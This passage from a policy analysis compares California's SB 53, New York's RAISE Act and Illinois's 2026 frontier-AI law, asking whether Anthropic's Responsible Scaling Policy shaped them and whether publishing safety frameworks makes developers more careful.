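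Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws. The Illinois law adds an annual independent audit for developers with revenue above $500 million, starting in 2028. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

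Auditors will check only whether companies comply with "their own standards", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. A company with low standards could therefore pass easily. Companies also hire their own auditors. The audit is still an improvement, since an auditor can find a broken promise that no employee has reported.

### Did Anthropic's policy shape these laws?

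The bill texts support Anthropic's claim that the principles behind its RSP and similar standards helped inform SB 53 and the RAISE Act. When it launched the RSP, Anthropic (2023) described it as "technical and organizational protocols" to help manage the risks of developing AI. Five months later, Wiener's SB 1047 required a "safety and security protocol", which it defined as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing the risks of developing and operating models. SB 53 uses almost the same definition for its frontier AI framework. The original RAISE bill, in the copy published by the New York State Senate, also required a "safety and security protocol".

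The phrase alone is not conclusive, because European data protection law has long required "technical and organisational measures". But the California Legislature acknowledged the companies' influence in SB 53's findings, where it declared that major developers had "already voluntarily established" publishing such frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. Supporters of SB 1047 had similarly reassured readers of their campaign site, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that many developers already tested for dangerous capabilities and had safety protocols. Wiener does not credit any company in his statement on SB 53 in the committee's analysis.

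Anthropic supported SB 53 in a letter reproduced by the Assembly committee, writing that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The committee listed no position from OpenAI, Google or Meta. Five business groups opposed the bill outright, and four more, including the Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. In a joint letter, three of those four objected to the penalties, the whistleblower rules and the reports on internal use more than to the idea of a framework. *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, by da Costa, reports that OpenAI supported the Illinois law and industry trade groups opposed it.

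Anthropic's claim is therefore right about the requirement to publish a framework, though several companies and METR share the credit. The claim is wrong if it means that SB 53 contains the if-then commitments of the first RSP. SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds and mitigations, but does not require it to promise to stop developing or deploying a model.

### A strong promise broken and a weak promise kept

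Suppose two companies have models that can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. Company A's published framework requires any such model to have filters that block detailed questions about dangerous pathogens. Company B says in its framework that it tests for biological risk internally, compares the results with thresholds it reviews regularly, and applies mitigations it considers appropriate. Both companies release their models without filters.

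Company A has broken SB 53 because it promised filters and left them out. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt or that the filters would have worked. Company B has probably complied. The attorney general could argue that its framework has too little detail to count as a description of its approach, but the law sets no minimum level of detail. The two models are equally dangerous, but from 2028 an auditor in Illinois would report Company A's failure and might find nothing wrong at Company B.

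SB 1047 could have applied to both companies. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, regardless of what the company's protocol contained.

### Does publication make companies more careful?

The case for disclosure is that outsiders can use what a company publishes. Bommasani and colleagues argue that journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify a technology's harms, and that legislators need to know what companies do before they can write better rules. Researchers at SaferAI could score twelve frameworks only because the companies had published them. Anthropic added in its letter that, without SB 53, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

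The objection is that a company is only at legal risk for promises specific enough to break, so a lawyer who read the example above would advise Company A to write like Company B. One reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on the forum LessWrong also feared that the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk would lead companies to talk less about such risks in interviews and blog posts. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should help, and a company can't stay silent in the reports it has to publish.

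Both sides can cite Anthropic's conduct. In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so the law did not prevent a company that had supported it from weakening its policy. At the same time, Anthropic began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap that it says is much more detailed than existing laws require. But the Roadmap is separate from Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, so the company probably faces no penalty under SB 53 for missing a Roadmap goal.

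Publication probably puts some pressure on companies, but the pressure is weakest on those that write the least. California could fix part of this problem, without deciding what counts as safe, by restoring a requirement from SB 1047. The bill would have made companies state their rules objectively enough for a third party to check whether they had followed them. Restoring that requirement would make it much harder to write a framework like Company B's.

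### Who sets, checks, enforces and changes the rules

California's law defines catastrophic risk, but each developer sets the capability thresholds at which that risk arises and decides how to respond when a model reaches them. New York's new office might eventually write more specific rules.

The states mostly check compliance indirectly. California has no inspectors for frontier models, so its attorney general depends on published documents, incident reports and employees who come forward. Illinois will add a yearly audit in 2028, but each company will choose and pay its own auditor.

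A company that breaks its framework can face a civil penalty, which was not possible under any of the voluntary schemes. The penalties are small for these companies, and SB 53 does not give any official the European Commission's power to block a release or withdraw a model.

A company can change its framework at any time. In California it has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but no one has to approve the change or accept the reasons. Company A could therefore have avoided the penalty by deleting its promise to use filters before it released the model. But only state legislators or Congress can remove the duty to have a framework.
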